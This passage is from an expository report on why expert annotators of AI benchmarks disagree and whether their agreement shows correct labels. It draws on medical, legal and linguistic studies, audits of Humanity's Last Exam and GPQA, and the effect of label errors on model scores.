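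The finding about missing information suggests how background might produce such differences. Psychiatrist B said in the interview that rating an answer meant imagining the person receiving it, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." In the chest-pain example, the patient gives no age or history, so an emergency physician may picture a 60-year-old smoker and a general practitioner an anxious 25-year-old, and each may grade the answer correctly for the patient they have in mind. If so, describing the patient more fully would remove some of the disagreement that comes from background. Nobody has tested this on the HealthBench labels, and doing so would be difficult without recorded specialties.

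Two other explanations fit the 61% as well. Some of it could come from personal habits unrelated to specialty or training, like that of the doctor who once missed a diagnosis in a farmer. Some of it is surely occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same breast biopsies twice agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time on borderline cases. The two researchers think such inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of their residual, but no HealthBench physician labelled the same case twice, so they can't confirm this from the data. Jafari and colleagues also lack repeat labels, which makes it hard to rule out measurement error as firmly as they do.

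A benchmark's builders could separate these explanations with little extra work by asking annotators for their specialty and experience, and giving each annotator a few items a second time, some weeks later. How often annotators contradict themselves would measure occasion noise. The builders could then compare how often same-specialty pairs and mixed pairs disagree on the same items. If the two rates were similar, background would matter little, at least within that profession. If mixed pairs disagreed much more often, the choice of specialists would be changing the labels, even though every specialist had the same average.

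## How do an annotator's language and country change the labels?

Two cardiologists can have different first languages and work in different health systems. Language and country usually go together, so it is easy to confuse three kinds of knowledge that affect labels separately. Fluency is understanding an item as its intended readers would, including its hints and hedges. Linguistic training is the ability to analyse language, for example to tell a sentence that criticises a person from one that reports a feeling. Knowledge of local practice includes which drugs pharmacies stock, which number to dial for an ambulance and which clauses the courts enforce. For example, a lawyer from Glasgow can understand the wording of a Texan contract without knowing whether a Texan court would uphold it.

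### Linguistic training

Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had 24 linguistics undergraduates label sentences from 22 TED talks, two on each of 11 subjects. The students first decided whether a sentence evaluated anything. If it did, they marked whether it expressed a feeling, judged a person's conduct or appreciated a thing, and they could mark more than one. They had studied this scheme, which comes from a linguistic theory of evaluation, in a semester-long course. A senior linguist with experience of the theory labelled 440 of the sentences, and the researchers used those labels as the reference.

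The table shows agreement on the first decision, whether a sentence is evaluative. The words in the table are the usual labels for ranges of kappa, included where the paper gives them.

| Subject of the talks | Students with each other (kappa) | Students and the linguist together (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Education, technology | Moderate, 0.51 or more | Moderate |
| Politics | Moderate, 0.51 or more | Fair |
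| Entertainment | Moderate, 0.51 or more | Slight |
| Philosophy, science | Moderate | Moderate |
| Art | Moderate | Fair |
| Medicine | Low | Fair |
| Business | Low | Slight |
| History | Among the two lowest | Fair |
| Psychology | Among the two lowest | None |

In entertainment, the students agreed with each other but not with the linguist, so they seem to have shared an interpretation of the scheme that the linguist rejected.

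Psychology scored low on both measures, but the reason is unclear. Each student worked on only two talks from a single subject, so the psychology score depends on which students took psychology. Imamovic and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of students affected the results, and they also blame weak English, tiredness, lack of interest and trouble understanding the subject matter. The guideline may have lowered the scores further, because students were supposed to label only the speaker's own feelings, and psychology talks presumably describe other people's feelings more often than most talks do.

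Even two students with an excellent command of English disagreed over whether "We have knowledge" is evaluative. Other annotators have also found the categories hard. Imamovic and colleagues cite a 2012 study of book reviews in which two annotators reached average F-scores of only 0.52 to 0.59 on the same three categories.

The researchers also tested language models, and the best result after further training was an F1 of 0.77 against the linguist's labels. They conclude that models come closer to the trained linguist than the students do, but they chose the models' instructions by checking which version best matched that linguist, and an F1 score can't be compared directly with the students' alphas. A semester of training was not enough to make labels reliable under this scheme. The study doesn't measure how much linguistic training changes labels, because it had no untrained group and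 only one senior linguist.

### First language

Most of the evidence on first language comes from research on hate speech, where a label can depend on slang, irony or the force of an insult. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which non-native speakers of English labelled significantly fewer tweets as hateful than native speakers. All the annotators lived in the United States, so country of residence can't explain the difference, though their upbringing might.

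*Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), a set of slides with preliminary results, describes an experiment in which 1,007 people labelled the same 20 tweets under six versions of the task. The version of the task also affected the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when the question about offensive language came first. Any first-language effect has to be judged against shifts of this size, which come from the layout of the task alone.

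Differences between individual annotators explained only 3% of the variability in the labels. That is close to the 2.4% explained by physicians' leniency in HealthBench, and the 3% figure probably has the same limitation.

Non-native speakers might label fewer tweets as hateful because they miss slang and sarcasm, or because insults feel weaker in a second language. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) tested the second idea in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, using labels from 22 fluent English speakers whose first language was German. Each person labelled 96 short texts, half in English and half in German, then labelled them again at least two weeks later with half of the texts switched to the other language.

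People repeated their own label 77% of the time when the language of the text changed and 72% when it stayed the same. If language affected how hateful a text seemed, switching should have made them less consistent. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, but it doesn't support the idea that insults lose enough force in a second language to change the label. Missed slang or a different upbringing seems a likelier explanation for Beck's result, since fluent bilinguals would miss less slang.

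The experiment also measures occasion noise, which the medical datasets could not. Annotators contradicted themselves on about a quarter of the texts. The instructions were deliberately minimal, and stricter ones might have made the annotators more consistent. Abercrombie and colleagues also compared the group's majority vote with the labels that the original annotators had given the texts in English. Kappa was 0.48 for the English texts and 0.40 for the German translations. They doubt that a translated text can simply keep its original label.

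Riedler, Orth and colleagues (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2026) give more recent evidence from people who mostly learned English as a second language. The annotators did a textual entailment task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The 21 annotators included seven native speakers of Italian and five of German. They had started learning English at about eight years old on average, and rated their own reading at 5.7 out of 6. Five annotators labelled each of 225 sentence pairs, then labelled the same pairs with a photograph in place of the first sentence.

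All five annotators agreed on 105 of the 225 sentence pairs, and two annotators gave the same label 73% of the time, by the pair-counting method used for Fleiss' kappa. When a photograph replaced one sentence in each pair, all five agreed on 92 items and the pairwise figure fell to 69%. If difficulty with English had caused much of the disagreement, the photographs should have reduced it. But disagreement rose on 85 items and fell on 63, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero.

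This evidence is indirect, because the second sentence was still in English and photographs add their own ambiguities. Riedler and colleagues don't break the results down by first language and had no group of native speakers for comparison. But the annotators' explanations suggest causes other than language. They disagreed about whether a dog playing with a football must be happy, and about whether two snarling dogs were pit bulls, which depends on knowing dog breeds.

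### When there is only one annotator per language

Comparing languages requires at least two qualified annotators in each, and few projects manage this. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) studied whether what a model writes when asked for a neutral text on a political topic shifts with the language of the request. They tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, and used a program to place each passage on a scale between the case for a position and the case against it. To check the program, they asked people to rate passages on a five-point scale from strongly opposing to strongly supporting.

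Three people did all the rating, each in languages they spoke at a native or bilingual level. Two of them rated English passages, and their weighted kappa on the 95 passages they both rated was 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.74. They gave the same score to 62% of these passages and were within one point of each other on 90%. Spanish, Greek and Russian had one rater each, so no agreement score exists for those languages. The other 12 languages had no human ratings.

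When the researchers averaged the ratings by topic, the program's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.68 to 0.77 in English, Spanish and Russian, but at 0.51 in Greek. The program may be worse at Greek, the one Greek rater may be unusual, or the difference may be chance. A second Greek rater would have helped to separate these explanations. The paper's main finding is a difference between languages, so the missing raters matter more than they would in a study of English alone. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that their panel is small and make no claims about individual passages.

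### Translated benchmarks and local practice

A benchmark's reference labels can be right in one country and wrong in another, even when well translated. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) checked how well HealthBench fits the Japanese health system. About 17% of the conversations contained something that did not fit, but the grading criteria depended much more on the country. Of 5,000 criteria, 1,956 applied directly, 2,855 needed adjustment and 189 did not apply at all.

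*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a version of HealthBench that clinicians reviewed for use in Japan, adjusts criteria to fit Japanese practice. For example, emergency advice has to mention 119, the Japanese ambulance number, or #7119, a telephone advice line. Advice to consult an insurer's list of approved providers becomes advice about screening through a city, an employer or public health insurance. The benchmark also replaces the American Heart Association's blood-pressure stages with those of the Japanese Society of Hypertension. A clinic reading of 132 over 82 is stage 1 hypertension under the American system but not hypertension under the Japanese one, so a model that gives the correct Japanese answer would lose credit under the original criterion.

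*Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models repeatedly made critical mistakes over t-PA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, because the standard dose is 0.6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in Japan and 0.9 in most Western countries. A translated benchmark that kept the Western dose as its reference label would mark the mistake as correct. The Japanese evaluation's labels came from the right country but had little other support. It covered ten cases, and a single physician both played the patient and graded the answers, so nobody could measure agreement.

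Some benchmarks avoid translation by using questions written for one country, as ClinConsensus does for China. *VM14K* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark covering 34 medical topics, draws on local teaching materials because translated questions can lose clinical detail and may not match how local doctors train and practise. Local teaching materials avoid answers based on foreign practice, but they may still differ from what clinics can provide.

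A benchmark built on published guidelines has the same problem, because someone has to choose the guideline. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) uses *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. The paper acknowledges that this single editorial source may differ from national guidelines, and that poorer countries may lack the tests and drugs the recommendations rely on.

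### The Rwanda evaluation

The largest of these projects to use local raters comes from Rwanda, where community health workers with limited training provide much of the frontline care. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 of these workers, who recorded them in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Five language models and a group of Rwandan doctors and nurses then answered the questions.

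Six general practitioners from one district hospital rated the answers to 524 of the questions, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. All six spoke both languages and had three to five years of clinical experience. They used 11 criteria, each on a 5-point scale. The researchers worked with Rwandan partners to adapt the criteria from a form that Google had developed for its own medical model, so that they covered whether an answer showed understanding of the local context and avoided demographic bias.

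In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) then gave the same answers to five automatic judges. They counted a judge as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of the clinicians'.

| Automatic judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Tendency compared with the clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 | Close overall, sometimes higher and sometimes lower |
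| MedGemma | 3 | More lenient |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsher on 8 criteria |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | More lenient on 8 criteria |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | More lenient |

A weighted mix of three judges matched the clinicians' scores on five criteria, but the researchers had chosen the weights to fit those same scores. All the judges date from 2025, and newer models may do better. The judges did worst on demographic bias, where nearly all of them gave every answer a perfect score and the clinicians did not. They did not fail in this way on understanding of the local context. Four of the five judges differed more from the clinicians in Kinyarwanda than in English, by 0.05 to 0.24 points, though for Gemini the increase could be chance.

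The clinicians' agreement is hard to interpret. Two of them scored each answer and then discussed any criterion on which they were more than one point apart, with a third clinician leading the discussion. The researchers removed 18 questions on which the two could not settle their differences, and they kept no record of the scores before discussion. The clinicians' alpha of 0.55 therefore reflects only the scores that remained after discussion and the removal of those questions. The average weighted kappa between two clinicians was only 0.32, which is low for scores that were never more than a point apart. This is probably because most answers had similar scores, near the top of the scale.

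Williams and colleagues think the gap between clinicians and judges mainly reflects the clinicians' knowledge of the local context. That may be true, but the study can't show it, because the judges differ from the clinicians both in country and in being language models, and they disagreed widely among themselves. Measuring the effect of country would require clinicians from another country to rate the same answers with the same form. Another team could do this, since the dataset is public and the answers exist in English.

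Some results suggest that local knowledge mattered less than one might expect. The Rwandan raters scored all five models higher than Rwandan clinicians on every criterion, including understanding of the local context. Rutunda and colleagues suggest that the raters preferred the models' longer and more structured answers. If so, the raters may have rewarded thoroughness even on the criterion meant to capture local fit. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a similar study in Kenya, describes its findings as consistent with Rwanda's and also identifies a need to adapt models to local languages and conditions.

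The Rwandan data also show why first language is a poor guide to professional fluency. When clinicians could choose which language to answer in, general practitioners tended to choose English, probably because they had trained in it, while nurses tended to choose Kinyarwanda. The clinicians' scores did not depend on the language they chose.

### Does pooling countries give a better label?

As with crowd workers, pooling annotators from several countries improves a label only if they make their mistakes independently. It doesn't help when they disagree because each is right about their own country. Suppose three American and two Japanese physicians vote on whether an answer gives the correct dose of t-PA. The majority picks the American dose, so the label is wrong for patients in Japan. Averaging their doses instead would give 0.78 milligrams per kilogram, which neither country recommends.

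A pooled agreement score may not reveal differences between countries. For example, five physicians from each of two countries might label 100 items, with everyone agreeing on 90 and the two countries giving opposite labels on the other 10. On those 10 items, 20 of the 45 pairs of physicians still agree, so observed agreement across all 100 items is 94%. If the labels "met" and "not met" are about equally common, Fleiss' kappa is 0.89, which counts as "almost perfect", although a tenth of the labels are wrong in one of the countries.

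A better check is to compare agreement within and between countries. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared how often pairs of countries gave English-language posts the same label with how often randomly formed groups of annotators did. The two rates would be about the same if country made no difference. Closely related countries agreed more than the random groups, and culturally distant ones agreed significantly less. Builders of medical and legal benchmarks could run the same test if they recorded where their annotators practise.

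Whether physicians from different countries agree on a criterion often depends on how specific it is. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) compares guidelines for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. The American guideline and the one for German-speaking countries both aim to find patients at high risk of fractures. The American guideline combines bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while the calculator for German-speaking countries uses about 50 variables in addition to bone density, sex and age. Physicians from both places could agree on a criterion that the answer recommends assessing fracture risk with an accepted tool, but they would disagree on one that names the American calculator.

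Pooling labels therefore seems reasonable for criteria about a shared goal and for linguistic questions, such as whether a reply is clear. Criteria that name a dose, a telephone number or a legal rule need annotators from the relevant country, and probably a separate label for each country. The same applies to mixed panels in law, because a majority vote among Chen and colleagues' attorney editors, most of whom had worked in American jurisdictions, would usually give the American answer on whether a clause is enforceable.

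Many items omit the user's country, so each annotator probably assumes their own. The chatbot can't know the country either, which is close to the complaint of the psychiatrist who stressed cultural context. Naming the country in the question would easily remove that ambiguity. In the chest-pain example, annotators who read "I live in Osaka" would know whether the answer should mention 119 or 911.

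## Does high agreement show that the labels are correct?

The usual argument that agreement shows correctness depends on annotators making mistakes independently, so that one annotator's error on an item does not make another's more likely. Specialists who share a textbook, an employer or a guideline may well not meet that condition. Five American physicians, for example, could all agree on a dose of t-PA that is wrong for a patient in Japan.

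### Turning agreement into accuracy

Suppose two physicians label items "met" or "not met", every item has one right label, and each physician is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. With only two labels, two wrong labels always match, so the physicians agree on 82% of items.

The calculation also works backwards. If A is observed agreement and p is each annotator's accuracy, then

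A = p² + (1 − p)²

and therefore

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

An agreement of 0.82 gives an accuracy of 0.90, and researchers can calculate this without knowing any of the correct labels. The equation also has a second solution, 0.10, which they rule out by assuming that annotators do better than chance. The formula only works if both annotators are equally accurate, since an agreement of 0.82 also fits one physician who is always right and another who is right 82% of the time. With three annotators, there are three pairwise agreement scores, which are enough to estimate a separate accuracy for each annotator. Methods that weight crowd workers by their estimated reliability generally use this idea.

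If the two physicians made errors independently, the labels they agree on would also be very reliable. They would agree on 82 of every 100 items, and 81 of those 82 labels would be correct.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Now suppose that the physicians' training leads them all to accept the same wrong label on 15% of items. For example, they might all have learned to count "go if it gets worse" as a referral to emergency care. Each physician departs from the shared view on only 2% of items, at random.

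High agreement does not show that the labels are correct, because annotators can make the same mistakes. Suppose two physicians each choose between two labels for 100 items, and without slips both would label the same 85 correctly and the other 15 incorrectly. If each independently slips on 2% of items, they agree when neither slips or both do, which is 0.98² + 0.02² = 96% of the time. Each is right on 98% of the 85 items and 2% of the other 15, for an accuracy of 84%.

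| | Independent errors | A shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Each physician's true accuracy | 90% | 84% |
| Observed agreement | 82% | 96% |
| Kappa, if both labels are equally common | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy according to the formula | 90% | 98% |
| Wrong labels among agreed items | 1% | 15% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote of five | 99% | 85% |

The physicians who share a mistake are less accurate, but their agreement is much higher. No agreement statistic could distinguish them from physicians who are right 98% of the time and share no mistake, because both groups could produce the same labels.

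Agreement limits how accurate annotators can be, even if their errors aren't independent. When two annotators disagree on an item with one right label, one of them is wrong. Two physicians who agree on 82% of items therefore can't average more than 91% accuracy. Their average could be as low as 9% if they are wrong on every item they agree on. If each item has a single right label, low agreement therefore proves that the annotators made errors, but high agreement shows only that their labels could be accurate.

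Agreement is also weaker evidence that labels are correct when there are fewer possible answers. Two chemists who separately calculate the same six-digit number are unlikely to have reached it through unrelated mistakes, though both may have used the same wrong formula. When the only labels are "met" and "not met", two annotators who both mislabel an item always agree. Agreement of 90% on rubric criteria is therefore weaker evidence than agreement of 90% on calculated answers.

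High agreement does not show that the labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to witnesses of an event. It is hard to know what happened when witnesses contradict each other, but two witnesses who agree may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

### Low agreement with sound labels

Agreement can also be low when nobody has made a mistake. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes an example from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. The question is about Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of loading cycles it survives. The solver has to choose a maximum number of cycles. The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice. Two engineers who chose differently would disagree, and both answers would be defensible.

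The reference label is sound in that a competent engineer could give it, but the benchmark wrongly treats it as the only right answer. A low agreement score among engineers would have revealed this error. Researchers who blamed the low score on careless annotators might replace the engineers and leave the question unchanged. James warns against this interpretation and lists linguistic ambiguity, inconsistent criteria and the design of the annotation tool among the other sources of disagreement.

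Whether annotators disagree at random or in a consistent pattern can matter more than how much they disagree. In 2008, Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta used simulated data to study programs that learn from human labels. The programs tolerated low reliability if the disagreement looked like random noise. When it followed a pattern, the programs learned the pattern too, which made their test results look better than they were. This could happen even when agreement was 0.8.

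### Raising the score without better labels

Several common practices can raise a reported agreement score while the labels stay as wrong as before.

- **Choosing similar annotators.** Colleagues tend to make the same mistakes, which count as agreement. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their six clinicians from one company.
- **Discussing items before labelling.** Suppose two annotators are unsure how to read a criterion and label 20 borderline items at random. They agree on about 10. If a calibration session settles on one reading, they agree on all 20, and their labels for those items are then all right or all wrong. The score is the same either way.
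- **Dropping split items.** If errors are independent, this removes most of the wrong labels. In the example of the shared mistake, it raises agreement from 96% to 100% and leaves 15% of the labels wrong.
- **Dropping annotators.** Removing whoever disagrees most with the others nearly always raises the score.
- **Reporting agreement after adjudication.** By then the annotators have already settled their differences, as the Rwandan clinicians had when Williams and colleagues calculated their alpha.
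- **Hurrying the annotators.** James notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which can raise agreement for the wrong reasons.

Some of these practices are sensible, and a good calibration session does improve labels, but a higher agreement score is not evidence that the labels improved. A paper can avoid most of this problem by reporting agreement on the first independent labels and listing everything the builders later removed.

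### Six lawyers and the EU AI Act

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) is unusually open about the effect of dropping annotators. The benchmark tests whether language models can judge if an AI system complies with the EU AI Act. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems, such as a credit-scoring tool, and each excerpt concerned one article of the Act.

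The six annotators were law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, and all listed regulation as a specialty. They attended a training session on the Act, and then three of them scored each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). A co-author with a law degree checked the quality of the labels during the work, which may have made the scores more similar.

Alpha was 0.651, just below Krippendorff's lower cut-off. Two annotators had opposite biases, of −0.917 and +0.600 points. Without them, alpha was 0.786. Marino and colleagues reported both alpha values but kept all six annotators in their analyses, "to avoid post hoc exclusion".

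One reading is that the lower figure makes the lawyers look more confused about the law than they were. A leaning of this kind is mostly a difference in leniency, so the two annotators may have ranked the excerpts much as the others did but used the scale differently. On this view, 0.786 better reflects how consistently trained lawyers can apply the Act. The benchmark's builders could keep the two annotators and correct their scores for the leaning.

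On the other reading, alpha is higher because annotators were removed for disagreeing. This would usually raise alpha even if the six lawyers differed only by chance. The strict annotator may also turn out to be right, since courts have not yet interpreted the Act and the technical standards that will spell out its duties are unfinished. The remaining four may agree because they share a moderate view of the law.

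Both readings can be true, because the first concerns reliability and the second validity. The figure of 0.786 may describe fairly well how consistently the other four apply the Act, but it is not evidence that their interpretation is correct. Keeping all six therefore seems right for a benchmark that treats the labels as correct.

The choice of annotators also affects the reference label, which is the median of the three scores. If two annotators give an excerpt 3 and 4, a strict third annotator who gives it 2 makes the median 3, and a lenient one who gives it 5 makes the median 4. In one analysis, Marino and colleagues count scores of 4 and 5 as compliant, so the third annotator would determine whether the system is counted as complying with the law.

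The annotators disagreed most about an excerpt on risk management for a credit-scoring system, which they scored 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, although the annotator who gave it 1 may have noticed a violation that the other two missed. The scores don't show whether this happened, but the dataset includes the annotators' written reasons, so another lawyer could check.

The instructions used to generate the excerpts provide a partial check on the labels that does not depend on the annotators. The researchers instructed a language model to make a third of the excerpts compliant and to include a particular violation in each of the others. The annotators gave 154 of the 360 scores as 4 or 5, meaning compliant. At most 120 of these were for excerpts meant to be compliant, so at least 34 were for excerpts meant to contain a violation. Either the model failed to include the violation, or the annotators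 overlooked it or thought it unimportant.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Measuring how often expert labels are wrong requires checking them again. HLE has had more of these audits than most expert benchmarks. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI that introduces HLE, reports that nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the questions. A question went forward only if leading models of the time failed it. Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed it, but the builders did not expect them to verify the whole solution. Many reference labels therefore rested on one person's answer.

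Testing the questions against models probably increased the share of wrong labels. A model that answers correctly appears to fail when the reference answer is wrong, so questions with wrong reference answers pass the test easily. The builders logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong reference answer and nearly all of those passed, they would make up about 16% of the questions that went to reviewers.

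Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, also traces the errors to this rule and describes an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature. FutureHouse used its own search agent and independent specialists to check the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, HLE's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

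HLE's builders dispute the figure. Their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They argue that one reviewer often misses a decisive source that another knows, such as a decades-old paper. Some answers also come from contributors' own unpublished experiments. Some outside reviewers checked whether an answer was supported on its own, when the question asked only for the best of the listed options.

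These are reasonable objections, and a conflict with one published paper doesn't prove an answer wrong. But the builders were judging their own benchmark, and their process gave each question's author a chance to persuade the reviewers. Also, nobody else can confirm an answer that rests on unpublished experiments. When one expert's objection was enough for the builders to count a question as faulty, their figure rose from 18% to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong.

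The builders also estimated a disagreement rate for the whole public set. Students from leading American universities solved a sample of 200 questions in full, and organisers, authors and students discussed the errors until they agreed. After the builders had removed or revised some types of question, a second sample of 200 gave a rate of 15.4%, with a sampling margin of about five points either way.

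*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, one of two later audits of different parts of HLE, closely reviewed the 99 physics questions that required an exact answer and several steps of reasoning. It found that 16 of them, or about 16%, had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. That is close to the builders' 15.4%, though the sample is small and leaves out recall questions.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists first judged each question, answer and worked solution. Several language models then attempted each question eight times, and reviewers at the company Alibaba made the final decision. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs for the questions that looked repairable, and the Alibaba reviewers chose one proposal or combined them.

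| Questions checked | Who checked them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 321 in chemistry and biology | FutureHouse's search agent and outside specialists | About 30% contradicted by published research |
| A subset in biology, chemistry and health | Several reviewers for HLE's builders, with replies from authors | About 18% disputed, or 25% if one objection is enough |
| 200 from the whole public set | Students from leading universities | 15.4% disputed |
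| 99 in physics | Researchers studying models' physical reasoning | 16 wrong answers |
| All 2,500 | Outside specialists, language models and Alibaba's reviewers | 668 accepted unchanged, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

The 73% in the last row includes questions with correct answers, because many revisions corrected only the worked solution or the notation. It also includes the uncertain group, which contains questions that the reviewers lacked the expertise to judge. In biology and medicine, Zhai and colleagues found wrong answers in 38% of the questions they had not accepted unchanged. If the questions not accepted unchanged made up 73% of biology and medicine, as they did across all subjects, about 28% of the answers in biology and medicine would be wrong, close to FutureHouse's figure.

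Their audit has weaknesses too. Alibaba develops language models and tested some of them on the revised benchmark. The audit also used models' answers to help identify faulty questions, so the corrections may favour answers that models tend to give.

One of the revisions shows how hard the final judgement can be. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model accepts the draft when both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100%, because graphics processors do the two calculations in slightly different ways. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. An engineer who has run the test on real hardware could defend the original answer with the kind of hands-on knowledge that HLE's builders say they wanted to include.

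### Audits of GPQA and examination questions

GPQA had a stricter check than HLE. For its Diamond subset, two other specialists had to reach the question writer's answer, so a wrong answer could remain in the subset only if both also chose it.

If errors were independent, keeping only the questions on which both specialists chose the question writer's answer would remove nearly all the wrong answers. Suppose 10% of the writers' answers were wrong, and each specialist had a 65% chance of choosing the right option and an equal chance of choosing each of the other three. Both specialists would choose a writer's wrong answer only 1.4% of the time, compared with 42% for a right answer. About 0.4% of the remaining answers would be wrong, or fewer than one of the 198 questions in the subset.

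*FindTheFlaws* (2025) had 20 specialists, 17 of them with a doctorate in a relevant field, check the subset again. It marked seven questions (3.5%) as unreliable because the new specialists disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of the original specialists had also doubted the answer. The new specialists could be mistaken, and they started from the question writers' explanations, which may have made them less likely to object. Still, seven is well above what independent errors would predict, so the question writers and the original specialists may have made some of the same mistakes or misread some questions in the same way.

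Even so, 3.5% is much lower than any estimate for HLE. GPQA's questions are easier to check because they have four options and a worked explanation, but the difference is probably also due to GPQA requiring two people to reach the answer for themselves.

Other audits use language models to choose which items to recheck. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) flagged questions on which all seven of its model runs agreed on an option other than the reference answer. This again treats agreement as evidence of correctness, with models in place of human annotators, and the paper warns that models may share a gap in knowledge or misread a question in the same way. Its hand check of three GPQA questions supports the warning. The check found independent evidence of a wrong label for only one question. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

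*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for questions that stronger models miss more consistently than weaker ones. It flagged six of 165 GPQA questions but treated the reference answers as correct, because people outside the field could not judge them. Stronger models tended to choose the same plausible option marked wrong on these questions. That option may have misled the models, since GPQA's wrong options were written to attract people without training in the field, or it may actually be right.

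*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used a similar rule for statistics examinations. It checked a reference answer by hand only if at most one of its models had matched it. These checks found two wrong reference answers in a 28-question high-school exam and none in two other exams. The rule would miss any wrong reference answer that two or more models had matched, so the exams may contain more than two errors.

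Medical examination questions have errors as well. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an error rate of about 6.7% for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, with errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. The benchmark's average could therefore understate the error rate among its medical questions.

### Evidence from outside the panel

Agreement can't reveal a mistake that the annotators share, so evidence that the labels are correct has to come from something they don't have in common. The most direct evidence is an outcome. For advice about chest pain, researchers could check whether patients who received similar advice reached hospital in time. They would need many patients, because some people who wait come to no harm and some who hurry die anyway. Many medical benchmarks use invented conversations, which have no outcomes. In law, a court's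 decision on a clause could serve the same purpose. AIReg-Bench may one day have such a check, once courts and standards bodies have settled what the Act requires.

Published guidelines are easier to check labels against. Someone outside the project wrote them, usually after reviewing the research, and anyone can see whether a label follows them. But the annotators probably trained on the same guidelines, in which case a match shows that they remembered the guideline, not that the guideline is right.

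The easiest check for benchmark builders to arrange is to have a different group label the items without seeing the reference labels. *HEART-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about which decision a given character would make, did this with 176 questions. Three experts who had not helped build it each chose the most likely of four options. All three chose the reference answer on 157 questions, and two of the three did on the other 19. A fourth expert, who could see the reference answers, then reviewed those 19 and upheld all of them. The blind choices are good evidence that other people read the questions as the builders did. The fourth expert's approval adds less, since someone who knows the official answer can easily find reasons for it.

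Blind relabelling can reveal more errors when the second group differs more from the first. In the earlier example, the first group shared a mistake on 15 items in 100. If the second group shares mistakes on 15 different items, the groups will disagree on 30 items, and these will include all the errors of both groups. If 10 of the mistakes are common to both groups, they will disagree on only 10 items, and the 10 common errors will stay hidden. A second panel from the same hospital could therefore agree with the first almost perfectly, and that agreement would be little evidence that the labels are correct. A panel from another specialty, school of thought or country is a harder test.

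The checkers should also review items on which the first group was unanimous, because adjudicators usually see only the split items and so miss mistakes that the whole group shared. If a second group checked a random sample of 100 unanimous items and found no errors, the error rate among all such items would probably be below 3%, provided that the second group did not share the first group's mistakes.

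## How do unreliable labels affect model scores and automatic judges?

When a reference label is wrong, a model that answers correctly usually loses credit, while one that makes the same mistake as the annotators is marked correct. Wrong labels therefore lower the scores of good models and can cause a worse model to rank above a better one.

### Errors that the model does not share

Suppose that "met" and "not met" labels are right 90% of the time, and that the label errors are independent of the models' errors. A model that is right on 90% of items then scores 82%, just as two physicians with that accuracy agree on 82% of items. A model that is right on 98% of items scores 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 88.4%. The benchmark therefore shows a 6.4-point gap between the models, although the true gap is 8 points.

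With two labels, if q is the share of labels that are right, then

measured gap = true gap × (2q − 1)

The measured gap between two models is 80% of the true gap on a benchmark with 90% correct labels, and 60% on one with 80% correct labels. The ranking stays the same on average, but chance can hide the smaller gap more easily. With 90% correct labels, the builders would need about 1.6 times as many items to detect the difference with the same confidence, assuming the two models' errors are unrelated.

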